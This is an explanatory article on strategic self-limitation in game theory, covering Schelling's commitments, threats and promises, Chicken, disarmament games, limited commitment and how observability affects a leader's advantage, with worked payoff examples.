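# Self-limitation as a strategic move: when a player gains by having fewer options, less knowledge or less ability

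## How having fewer options can help in a game

In game theory, self-limitation means that a player deliberately removes or weakens one of its own actions, sources of information, abilities or goals. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of all the parties, called players. A player can sometimes do better by visibly having fewer options, because the others act on what they expect that player to do. For instance, a negotiator who is under instructions not to concede may get a better price than one who is free to. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the idea in the 1950s, and he and others have since applied it to subjects as different as strikes and nuclear deterrence.

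### One person deciding alone

Having fewer options never helps someone who decides alone. Such a person picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Adding another option cannot lower that highest value, because the person can ignore the new option if it is worse.

The same goes for information that costs nothing. Take a choice between a safe act that pays 6 and a risky one that pays 10 or 0 with equal chances. The risky act is worth 5 on average, so the person plays safe and gets 6. With a free look at how the risk will turn out, the person gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, which averages 8. I. J. Good published a short general proof in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, brings the proof down to the order of two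 operations. Write g(k, j) for what finding k contributes to the expected value of act j. The uninformed person adds up over the findings and then picks one act for all of them, while the informed person picks the best act for each finding and then adds up:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the finding.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that looking does not change the thing one looks at. His counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. The proof also assumes that the person is certain to update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best act given those beliefs. The result holds in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory but fails in Richard Jeffrey's, which values an act partly for what it is evidence of.

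The first of these assumptions fails when there are other players. For each player, the state of the world includes the others' choices, which depend partly on what that player can do and knows. So an option that a player would never use can still change the result, as can a fact that others know the player has learned.

### Chicken

Two drivers, named Row and Column for their places in the table, head towards each other on a narrow road. Each must swerve or go straight. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how much each driver likes an outcome. Row's payoff is listed first.

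| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Row goes straight | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |

A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Column swerves, Row's best response is to go straight, which gives Row 5 instead of 3. If Column goes straight, Row's best response is to swerve, which gives Row 1 instead of −5. The same is true for Column with the roles reversed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Chicken has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, Row goes straight and Column swerves, and in the other they do the reverse. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could then gain 2 by going straight. The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy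 of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for focusing on equilibria. If a prediction is not an equilibrium, the players could not all believe it, because at least one of them would then want to depart from it.

The third equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each driver leaves the choice to chance. Suppose Column goes straight with probability q. Row expects a payoff of 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q from swerving and 5(1 − q) − 5q = 5 − 10q from going straight. Row will randomise only if these are equal, which happens at q = 1/4. By symmetry, Row also goes straight a quarter of the time, so each driver expects 2.5 and they crash one time in sixteen.

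In Chicken, the two payoffs add up to 6 in every cell except the crash, where the drivers lose 10 between them. They are in effect dividing 6 points, and both want to avoid the crash, so if one driver gives up the option to swerve, the other has a reason to make way. A zero-sum game has no outcome that both players want to avoid, because one player always gains exactly what the other loses. Dropping an action never helps there, since the opponent has no reason to make way.

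But the payoffs do not determine which driver should make way. Myerson discusses a similar game in which two people may each claim an asset worth V, and a fight costs each of them c. With V = 99 and c = 1, each claims 99 percent of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and fighting uses up the asset's whole value, so each person's expected payoff is 0. Custom or an arbitrator can prevent this by leading everyone to expect one particular person to claim. A player can also prevent it alone, through self-limitation.

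Suppose that Row throws her steering wheel out of the window before the start, and Column sees it. Row can no longer swerve, which removes the top line of the table. Column now has a choice between 1 and −5, so he swerves, and Row gets 5. In the mixed equilibrium each player expected 2.5, so Row's payoff has doubled and Column's has fallen to 1. Row would have gained 4 if she had otherwise been going to swerve while Column went straight, and nothing if Column had been going to swerve for her anyway. She gains only because Column responds by swerving. If he goes straight regardless with probability p, because he has not noticed or makes a mistake, Row expects 5 − 10p, which is more than 2.5 only when p is below 1/4.

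Row could announce that she will go straight, but the announcement would have to be credible, meaning that Column believes it because she will in fact go straight when the time comes. Row would like him to believe it whatever she means to do, and if she saw him coming straight at her, she would still do better to swerve.

### The power to bind oneself

Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he repeatedly saw the idea at work.

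In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling considers bargains in which a better price for one side is worse for the other, but both would accept any price within some range rather than lose the deal. Each side knows the other would retreat if it had to, so no price in the range is a natural place to stop. Schelling argues that one side often settles the matter by voluntarily and irreversibly sacrificing its freedom of choice: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

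Schelling's main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, and who wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. A true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so Schelling advises the buyer to make the claim true. He could move his business away from the neighbourhood, so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price. He does better to make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he would refuse, and a seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller accepts, the buyer gains $4,000 and never pays the forfeit.

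Union officials may do something similar when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation, until the officials could not settle for less than $2 even if they wanted to. Schelling compares such moves to the doctrine of the "last clear chance" in accident law. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves the other driver the last chance to prevent the crash. Schelling admits that an observer can seldom tell whether people who use the tactic have reasoned it out. The main danger he sees is that a player may commit irrevocably to demanding more than the other side can concede, which makes a deal impossible.

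### Commitments, threats and promises

A commitment, in the broad sense, is a step taken now that makes a later choice impossible or costly, so that others can rely on it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980; first published 1960) distinguishes ordinary commitments, threats and promises. An ordinary commitment, such as throwing out the steering wheel, fixes a course of action and has the same effect as moving first. A threat fixes a course of reaction, committing the player to respond to the other's misbehavior in a way that the player would by then rather avoid. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning rather than a threat, since she would want to call them anyway, but if she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat. Schelling thinks a promise is probably better defined as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release.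 He points out that the legal rights of a corporation include the right to be sued, which is useful because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow.

In Chicken, Row doesn't need a threat, because committing to go straight whatever Column does already gets her the best outcome she can have. In another of Schelling's games, where Column moves first and Row responds, Row needs both a threat and a promise.

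| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Row plays down | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

If neither player can commit to a move in advance, Column plays left, Row answers up, and Row gets 2. Column avoids right because Row would answer down and leave him with 0, but Row would prefer him to play right. Suppose she threatens to answer left with down. The threat alone doesn't change his move, because he would get 1 from left and still 0 from right. She must also promise to answer right with up. Column then gets 1 from left and 4 from right, so he plays right and Row gets 4. Row has given up the answer she would prefer to each of Column's moves, and she gains 2 by doing so.

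Schelling rejects an early view, held by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in *Games and Decisions*, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the threatened party more than the threatener. He argues that a Column who believes Row is bound to carry out her threat looks only at his own payoffs. He makes one exception, for games where players make mistakes, because the threatener may then have to carry out the threat, and the size of her own loss matters. This is also true of a plain commitment. If Row lost 500 in a crash instead of 5, a 1 percent chance that Column fails to swerve would lower the expected value of throwing away the wheel from 5 to just below zero.

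### Ulysses and the mast

People also bind themselves to control their own future choices, even when they face no opponent. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Strotz (1955), who uses that scene as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argues that a person will keep to a plan for spending over time only if they discount the future at a constant rate. The importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it is in 1957, so the person has no reason to change the plan. Someone who gives extra weight to the present will abandon the plan when 1957 arrives, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

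A person who foresees this can settle for the best plan they will actually follow, or can precommit, which means closing off the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have let him earn interest. He is puzzled that people do not precommit more often. He attributes this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which also makes people willing to pay to keep their options open.

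The ropes help Ulysses whether or not the Sirens know about them, but Row's missing wheel helps her only because Column knows it is missing. The result about lone deciders assumes that a person will later choose well by his present standards, and Ulysses would not. Row would choose perfectly well at every moment, yet she still gains from losing the choice. The distinction is not quite sharp, since Strotz describes a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", who might be players in a game with one another. Schelling also notes that a dieter who bets on keeping to the diet is using the bargainer's tactic against himself.

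### What a player can limit, and whether the limit is real

Actions are the simplest thing to give up, but Schelling's essay already has examples of most other kinds of self-limitation.

- Actions: a driver who is going too fast to stop no longer has the option of yielding.
- Information: if no message can reach a negotiator, news that the other side has committed itself cannot deter him from doing the same.
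- Accuracy: a person who simply disbelieves threats, even sound ones, gives others less reason to make them.
- Goals: a motorist can leave a claim to an insurance company, which has a reputation to protect in later cases and so can threaten more convincingly to sue.
- Computing power: a threat has no hold over a player who cannot work out what it implies.

A player can also fake any of these limitations, which is less risky if it works. If Row has hidden a spare steering wheel, she can still swerve when Column calls her bluff, and get 1 instead of −5. But a Column who suspects she has a spare has every reason to call her bluff. Schelling thinks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one, and that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Genuine ignorance or obstinacy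 may be the best protection for someone who expects a threat, because it is more likely to deter the threatener. It is also the most dangerous, because both sides lose if the threatener commits anyway.

Sometimes a player's resolve is neither fully real nor fully faked. A buyer who would pay up to twenty, and whose seller knows it, may feel firmly resolved not to go above sixteen because he is convinced that the seller will give in. If the seller does give in, Schelling doubts that "bluffing" describes what happened, since the buyer himself may not have known what he would do if the seller held out.

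## Giving up actions

In Chicken, Row gains by giving up an action she would sometimes want to use. A player can even gain by giving up an action she would always want to use, as in the following game.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Row plays bottom | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |

Row gets 1 more from top than from bottom whatever Column does, so top is strictly dominant. Column can work out that she will play it, so he plays right, which gives him 1 instead of 0, and Row gets 2. Now suppose Row visibly makes top impossible before the game starts. Column then plays left, which gives him 2 instead of 0, and Row gets 3. Column also gains from the change, since he gets 2 instead of 1.

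Having to play bottom lowers Row's payoff by 1, but Column's switch from right to left raises it by 2. Without the switch, for instance if Column had not noticed the deletion, she would have been worse off. In any game, a deletion cannot help Row if the other player goes on doing what he did before, because she was already playing her best response to that and the deletion gives her no new actions. So a deletion helps Row only if it changes the other player's action and she gains more from that change than she loses by giving up her own options.

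In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player doesn't gain by giving up her dominant action. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting is strictly dominant, and it leads both players to a poor result, just as top did. But if Row gives up defecting, Column still gets 4 from defecting and only 3 from cooperating, so he defects and Row's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Column's best response doesn't depend on Row's action, so she can't change it by removing her own options. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) draws the same contrast from work by the economist Ludovic Renou, that ruling out a threat can bring others to cooperate in some games, but no one-sided commitment of this kind produces mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

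Giving up an action can also hurt a player by changing what the other player does. If Row gives up going straight in Chicken, Column goes straight and Row gets 1, her lowest payoff without a crash.

### Why it never helps in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game every deletion is useless or harmful, and the proof is short. Write S for Row's set of actions, x for a mixed strategy, which gives each action in S a probability, y for a mixed strategy of Column's, and u(x, y) for Row's expected payoff. The most that Row can guarantee herself, whatever Column does, is her security level:

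v(S) = maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y), where x ranges over the mixed strategies on S

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that Row's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game is v(S), the most she can guarantee herself with mixed strategies on her action set S. She gets no more because Column can hold her to that amount and wants to. If Row deletes some actions and keeps a smaller set S′, every mixed strategy on S′ is still a mixed strategy on S, one that gives the deleted actions probability zero. Row is therefore maximizing over fewer strategies, so v(S′) ≤ v(S).

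In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and Row wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. She can expect 0 by choosing at random. If she gives up heads, Column shows heads every time and she always loses.

Deleting actions cannot raise a player's security level in other games either. In the game at the start of this section, deleting top lowers Row's security level from 2 to 1, because Column could now hold her to 1 by playing right. Her actual payoff still rises from 2 to 3, because Column prefers the 2 he gets from left to the 0 he would get from right. In a zero-sum game, he would prefer whichever action gave her less.

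### Showing one's hand in a Lotto game

One family of models seems to contradict this theorem. In the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins its value. The General Lotto game is an easier version in which a player's forces need to stay within the budget only on average. If the battlefields are worth 1 in total and the weaker player has a fraction g of the stronger player's budget, the weaker player expects g/2 in equilibrium and the stronger player expects the rest. Both randomise, since an opponent could exploit a predictable allocation.

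*Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) adds an opening stage to the game. One player, B, may publicly and irrevocably place forces on some of the battlefields. On each of these, the opponent, A, must either match B's forces and win the battlefield, or withdraw and lose it. The players then use their remaining forces in an ordinary Lotto game for the other battlefields.

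Suppose that B has a budget of 2, A has 1, and one battlefield is worth 0.8. Without the opening stage, B expects 0.75. If B commits slightly more than 1 to the big battlefield in the opening stage, A cannot match it, and B wins the 0.8. Both sides then have about 1 to spend on the remaining 0.2, so B expects about 0.9 in all. B gains by giving up its freedom to move about half of its forces, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

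The theorem still holds because the rules of the opening stage also restrict A. In the ordinary Lotto game, A only has to stay within its budget on average, so it could answer a known placement of slightly more than 1 by sending a little more than that to the same battlefield nearly every time. The match-or-withdraw rule prevents this reply. Chandan, Paarporn and Marden explain in *When showing your hand pays off* (2020) that the minimax argument would apply if A could still play its original mixed strategy over all the battlefields.

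Paarporn and colleagues prove that when both sides value the battlefields alike, only the stronger side can profit from such an announcement, and that a profitable placement on a single battlefield must exceed the opponent's entire budget. If the weaker player, B, has half of A's budget, it normally expects 0.25. On a battlefield worth 0.1, A will match anything B can place. B then loses the battlefield, and because both sides have placed the same amount there, A outnumbers B by more than two to one on the rest. On a battlefield worth only 0.03, B can make A withdraw, but only by placing about 30 percent of its forces there, which lowers its total expectation to about 0.20.

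A weaker player can gain by committing forces first if the two sides value the battlefields differently, so that the game is not zero-sum. Suppose there are two battlefields, worth 0.9 and 0.1 to B but 0.1 and 0.9 to A, and B has 80 percent of A's budget. The formulas of Paarporn and colleagues give three equilibria for the ordinary game, in which B expects about 0.92, 0.87 and 0.40. If B first places about two fifths of its forces on the battlefield it values more, A does better to withdraw from it than to match them, and B expects 0.92. The commitment barely raises B's expected payoff above that of the best equilibrium, but it removes the risk of ending up in one of the other two. Paarporn and colleagues report that the gain over the best equilibrium is usually at most 1 percent.

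A weaker player can also gain when another player faces the same opponent. Chandan and colleagues consider two defenders who face one adversary on separate fronts and do not cooperate. Suppose the adversary has a budget of 1 and the defenders have 0.8 and 0.6, and the first defender's front is worth 1.5 and the second's is worth 1. The adversary would normally send about 0.85 to the first front. Now suppose the first defender places just under 0.2 on a battlefield worth 0.5 within its front. The adversary matches this and takes the battlefield. The rest of the first front is worth 1 and is defended by slightly more than 0.6, so it is a slightly worse target than the second front. The adversary therefore sends 0.6 to the second front and only 0.2 to the rest of the first. In their scoring, which subtracts the value of lost battlefields, the first defender's score rises from about −0.09 to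 0.17, while the second defender's falls from about 0.75 to 0.

In this three-sided game, simply discarding forces never helps the player who does it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reports the same result and adds that a defender may gain by publicly giving the adversary part of the contested value. The defender needs to make its own front less attractive to the adversary, and having fewer troops there makes it more attractive.

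### Committing to one strategy or to a set

Deleting top from the first game committed Row to bottom, her only remaining action. She could do better by committing to a mixture. Suppose she binds herself to play top with probability p. Column expects 2(1 − p) from left and p from right, so he plays left as long as p is below 2/3. Row then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. By choosing p just under 2/3, she can get as close as she likes to 3⅔, compared with 3 from deleting top. She needs to play bottom just often enough for Column to prefer left, and playing it more often lowers her payoff.

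The leader is the player whose choice is fixed and seen first, and the follower is the one who responds. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) show in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, when the whole ranges of possible equilibrium payoffs are compared. Roughly, this is because the leader can always commit to her part of a Nash equilibrium, to which the follower's part is a best response. The same result holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. The conclusions also depend on the leader being able to mix, since a leader in matching pennies who had to commit to one side of the coin would lose every time.

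When only one player can commit, giving up actions is generally weaker than committing to a mixed strategy, as Deng and Conitzer (2017) note in *Disarmament Games*. It is often easier to arrange, though. An army can burn a bridge, but it is harder to show an opponent that it will retreat exactly a third of the time. Deng and Conitzer suggest that a player could build a reputation for the right frequencies or tie an action to an unrelated random event. For example, if 30 percent of days are cloudy, a player who cannot use an action on cloudy days can use it at most 70 percent of the time.

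Often a player can commit only to a range of actions and must choose within that range later. A firm that builds a large factory, for example, still has to decide how much to produce. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, give the leader a fixed list of subsets of her actions. She publicly picks one subset, and then chooses an action from it at the same time as the follower moves. The list might contain each action as its own subset, as in the Stackelberg model, where the leader moves first, or only the full set of actions, as in the Cournot model, where she cannot commit at all.

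In one of their examples, two identical firms choose how much to produce. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. A leader with full commitment produces 1, which keeps the follower out of the market, and earns 0.4. If the leader can commit only to a range, either less than 3/2 or at least 3/2, she picks the upper range and produces 3/2. Had she picked the lower range, the follower would have expected her to produce 5/11 and done the same, leaving her with about 0.124. Producing 3/2 is more than she would like, but it keeps the follower out and earns her 0.15.

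Bizzotto and colleagues prove that if the list divides the leader's actions into intervals, her payoff never falls below her lowest Cournot payoff or rises above her Stackelberg payoff. If the list divides them in other ways, she can do worse than if she had no power to commit. This can happen in the same duopoly if she must commit either to the quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3 or to all the other quantities. If she picks the second set, the firms may produce the usual 5/11 each, but there is also an equilibrium in which the follower expects her to produce only 1/8 and so produces a lot himself. She would then like to produce about 0.23, but she has ruled that out, and the best quantity she has left is 1/8. A leader who expects this equilibrium will choose the first set instead, produce 1/3 and earn about 0.081, a third less than the Cournot payoff. She could avoid this loss if the list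 also let her decline to commit.

### When both sides can restrict themselves

If both players can commit, their commitments may clash, as when both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels. But they can also restrict themselves in ways that leave both better off. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies games in which each player chooses a number from an interval, such as a price or a tax rate, and each player's payoff has a single peak for any given action of the other. Before playing, both players simultaneously restrict themselves to smaller intervals, and each sees the other's restriction. If they could commit only to single actions, they would end up at a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but with intervals they can also sustain other outcomes.

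Their main illustration is a treaty between two countries that tax mobile capital. In a simple numerical version, the rates t₁ and t₂ run from 0 to 2 on some scale, and country 1 collects t₁(1 + t₂ − t₁), so capital leaves as its rate rises above the other country's. Country 2's revenue has the same form. If the other country sets a rate of t, each country's best response is (1 + t)/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both set a rate of 1 and collect 1. If both set a rate of 2, each would collect 2, but no pair of self-imposed limits can keep them at 2, because either country would gain by committing to 1.5 instead.

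They can achieve a more modest result. Suppose country 1 commits to a rate of exactly 1.3 and country 2 commits to at most 1.15. Country 2's best response to 1.3 is 1.15, so its limit does not hurt it given country 1's commitment. Country 2 would have lowered its rate if country 1 had committed to a lower one, but its limit would have prevented it from raising its rate if country 1 had gone higher. Neither country regrets its commitment, and country 1 collects about 1.1 while country 2 collects about 1.32.

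Bade and colleagues prove that any outcome the players can sustain by restricting themselves can also be sustained when one player commits to a single action and the other gives up every action above, or every action below, the best response to it. At least one player must therefore be playing a best response. To see why, suppose that neither was. Each would be at the edge of a self-imposed limit, and would stay there if the other's action changed slightly. Either player could then have gained by committing to an action slightly closer to their best response, because the other would not have reacted.

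This also limits how much the treaties can help. Apart from special cases at the ends of the range, the outcomes are almost always inefficient, meaning that some other pair of actions would be better for one player and no worse for the other. In the tax example, both countries would do better still if country 2 dropped its limit. Country 1 would then lead with 1.5, country 2 would answer with 1.25, and they would collect about 1.13 and 1.56. Bade and colleagues show that this is typical. Suppose that as one player's action rises, the other's payoff either always rises or always falls, and the other's best response also moves in only one direction. Mutual restrictions can then make both players better off than in the Nash equilibrium only if letting one player lead would do so too.

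In one of their examples, best responses do change direction, and the restrictions achieve something that leadership cannot. Player 1's action harms player 2 badly, and the equilibrium payoffs are 1.33 for player 1 and −19.52 for player 2. If player 2 could lead, she would choose an action so high that player 1's best response was 0, and he would get nothing. Player 1 guards against this by giving up every action below 8/9. Player 2 can no longer push him to 0, so her best choice is to commit to 1/9, and he responds with 8/9. The payoffs are now 1.78 and −17.79, so both gain. Player 1 would not want to use the low actions in this outcome, but as long as he had them, player 2 could exploit his willingness to lower his action.

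When many outcomes are sustainable, the players may still settle on a poor one. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, find that a small cost of committing can solve this problem in some games. Suppose two hunters can each hunt stag, which takes both of them, or hare, which either can catch alone. Both hunting hare is an equilibrium, though both would prefer to share a stag. If committing is free, they may both commit to hare at the same time, and neither has a reason to change. If committing has a small cost, a hunter who expects the other to commit to hare would avoid the cost by hunting hare without committing. But an uncommitted hunter will follow the other to the stag, so the other would do better to commit to stag.

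Dutta and Ishii let the players restrict themselves over several rounds, or publicly give up the right to do so, so they have to rule out more elaborate ways of getting stuck than this one. They prove that the hunters catch the stag in every equilibrium where the commitments are not random. Neither hunter needs to give up anything to get there, since a hunter who could have forced the good outcome by committing, and did not, must expect it to happen anyway. Dutta and Ishii do not find that the power to commit makes outcomes more efficient in games generally.

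### Taking turns

Two countries that disarm usually do so in stages, so that neither is ever too exposed. Bade and colleagues find that, in their model, adding more rounds of commitment does not enlarge the set of outcomes the players can sustain. Stages do matter in Deng and Conitzer's model, where two players take turns giving up actions until one declines to give up any more, and then play the game that remains. This model could also describe two companies that sign a series of agreements not to use their patents against each other.

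This does not work in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma. Once Row has given up defecting, Column has no reason to do the same, since he can defect and get a payoff of 4. Deng and Conitzer add a third action, "painful", which is worse than defecting for the player who uses it, whatever the other does.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
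| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

At the start defecting is still strictly dominant, so both players get 1. Suppose Row gives it up. If they played now, Column would still defect, and Row would choose the painful action because cooperating would give her 0. They would get 0.5 each, which is worse for both, so Column now has a reason to give up defecting as well. If he does, cooperating becomes the dominant action for both, and they get 3 each. Column gives up defecting because that changes Row's action from painful to cooperating, and Row makes the first move because she expects him to follow. Neither of them ever uses the painful action, but without it Column could have taken advantage of Row after she gave up defecting.

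Deng and Conitzer give a general test for whether an equilibrium can support such a sequence. The test compares two payoffs at each step: the security level of the player whose turn it is, in the game as it then stands, and what she would get at the end of the sequence. If her security level is higher, she will stop and take it. If this never happens, the sequence can hold. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's security level rises to 4 once Row has given up defecting, which is more than the 3 he would get at the end. In the extended game, it is only 0.5.

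Checking a proposed sequence in this way is quick, but finding one is hard. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether disarmament can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. This holds even with three rounds, though the problem is easy with two. In the games they build for the proof, a player must keep half the points of a network, chosen so that every link touches at least one of them. If she leaves a link uncovered, her opponent gains by breaking off, and if she keeps too many points, she gains by breaking off herself. Planning the disarmament therefore means solving the network problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) proves a similar result for finding removals that are guaranteed to leave no player worse off.

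The difficulty disappears if players can give up an action gradually, each lowering a cap on how often she may use it. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row may defect with probability at most p and Column with probability at most q, both will defect as often as they are allowed, and Row's expected payoff is 3 + p − 3q. Lowering her own cap by 0.1 reduces her payoff by 0.1 and raises Column's by 0.3, so both gain if they lower their caps together. But if they know which step is the last, the player who is supposed to take it will refuse, since the other will make no further cut in return. The other player then has no reason to take the step before, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier step.

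Deng and Conitzer avoid this by using a random draw after each step to decide whether the disarmament ends, so neither player knows in advance which step will be the last. If the chance of stopping is 10 percent each time, the players do best to keep going as long as no step cuts a cap to less than about 37 percent of its previous level. After a deeper cut, the other player would do better to stop at once and take advantage of it. As the chance of stopping gets smaller, both players' expected payoffs approach 3. The negative result of Bade and colleagues comes from a model in which the number of rounds is fixed in advance, and their proof depends on the last round in which anyone tightens a limit.

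Gradual caps also work in many other games. If some combination of strategies would give each player more than their security level, Deng and Conitzer can construct a sequence of caps that ends with each player getting at least as much as that combination would give them. They also show how to compute the sequence efficiently. The result closely resembles the "folk theorem" for repeated games, in which players cooperate because they will meet again, except that here they play only once.

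The general result rests on a weak notion of equilibrium. Deng and Conitzer assume that if one player breaks off the sequence, the other does whatever hurts that player most, even if it hurts them both. A player who doubts that the other would carry out this threat might break off anyway. Their two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma avoid this problem because each player's action after a break is also the best response at that point.

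## Making a self-imposed limit believable

A limit helps Row only if Column changes his action because of it. For that, he has to learn of the limit before he acts and know that Row can't secretly undo it. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) points out that Schelling already required a commitment to be irreversible and reliably communicated. The earlier game shows why. Row gets 2 if she keeps top, her dominant action, and 3 if Column sees her give it up.

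| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Row plays bottom | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |

If Row makes top impossible and Column doesn't find out, he still expects top and plays right. Row then gets 1, less than the 2 she would get by doing nothing. If he finds out with probability q, her expected payoff is 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so she should go ahead only if q is greater than 1/2.

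Row gains nothing from limiting herself if Column learns of it only after he has moved. In Chicken, bad timing can even leave her worse off. If she throws out her steering wheel without noticing that Column's is already gone, they crash and she gets −5.

A limit can also fail even if Column sees it in time. Suppose Row locks top away in front of him, but he knows that she has a hidden key. Top still gives her 1 more than bottom whatever he does, so he expects her to use the key. He plays right, and Row gets the same 2 as before. The lock would work if using the key reduced her payoff by more than 1, so a limit doesn't have to be physically unbreakable.

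Column doesn't have to be certain of the limit either. If he thinks there is a probability r that Row can no longer play top, he expects 2r from left and 1 − r from right, so he plays left as long as r is above 1/3. Similar doubts arise when a player points to a contract with an agent, since the two may have signed another one in private. There is less reason for such doubts when the players are programs that can read each other's code.

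### Bagwell's argument

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that even a small chance of misreading Row's choice eliminates her advantage as leader.

Suppose Row decides, where Column can't see, whether to give up top. If she keeps it, she will play it, so she is in effect choosing between top and bottom, and she can't change her choice later. Column then gets a signal of her choice that is wrong one time in ten. Bagwell's argument concerns pure strategies, so Column expects one definite action from Row.

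1. Suppose Column is certain that Row has chosen bottom. If he gets a signal of top, he concludes that it is one of the false ones, because he has no doubt about Row and he knows that false signals occur.
2. He therefore plays left whatever the signal is.
3. But if he always plays left, Row does better to choose top, which gives her 4 instead of 3. Column's expectation was wrong, so this is not an equilibrium.
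4. Suppose instead that he is certain that Row has chosen top. He dismisses any signal of bottom and plays right. Row's best response is top, which gives her 2 instead of 1, so his expectation is correct.

The only pure equilibrium is top and right, and Row gets 2, as if Column had seen nothing. The argument holds even if the signal is wrong just one time in a million. It fails only when the signal is never wrong, because Column then can't dismiss a signal of top as an error. According to Huck and Müller, Bagwell's general result is that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the game in which both players move at the same time, provided the follower always has a single best response.

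### The reply

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. If Row sometimes chooses top, Column has a reason to pay attention to the signal, and if he does, Row has a reason to choose bottom most of the time.

In the example, suppose Column always plays left after a signal of bottom, and plays left with probability x after a signal of top. If Row chooses bottom, Column plays left with probability 0.9 + 0.1x, and her expected payoff is 2.8 + 0.2x. If she chooses top, he plays left with probability 0.1 + 0.9x, and her expected payoff is 2.2 + 1.8x. She will randomise only if these payoffs are equal, which happens at x = 0.375. Her expected payoff is then 2.875, compared with 3 when Column sees her choice perfectly and 2 when he sees nothing.

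Column must also be willing to randomise after a signal of top. Left and right are equally good for him only if he thinks the signal is twice as likely to be true as false. This requires Row to choose bottom with probability 9/11, or about 82 percent. True signals of top then occur 16.4 percent of the time (2/11 × 0.9) and false ones 8.2 percent of the time (9/11 × 0.1).

If the signal is wrong with probability e, Row's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 3 − e/(1 − 2e). Her payoff is 2.99 when one signal in a hundred is wrong and 2.5 when one in four is. If more than one in four is wrong, the equilibrium disappears, because playing top is then better for Row however Column responds to the signal, and her payoff returns to 2.

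The game has another mixed equilibrium, which is much worse for Row. She chooses bottom only about 5 percent of the time, and her expected payoff is 2.125. To justify expecting the better equilibrium, Van Damme and Hurkens combine two earlier theories of how players settle on one equilibrium among several, and show that the combination selects the one near the leader's preferred outcome. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find that a little noise almost always leaves at least one outcome of the noise-free game roughly intact. The exceptions occur when payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.

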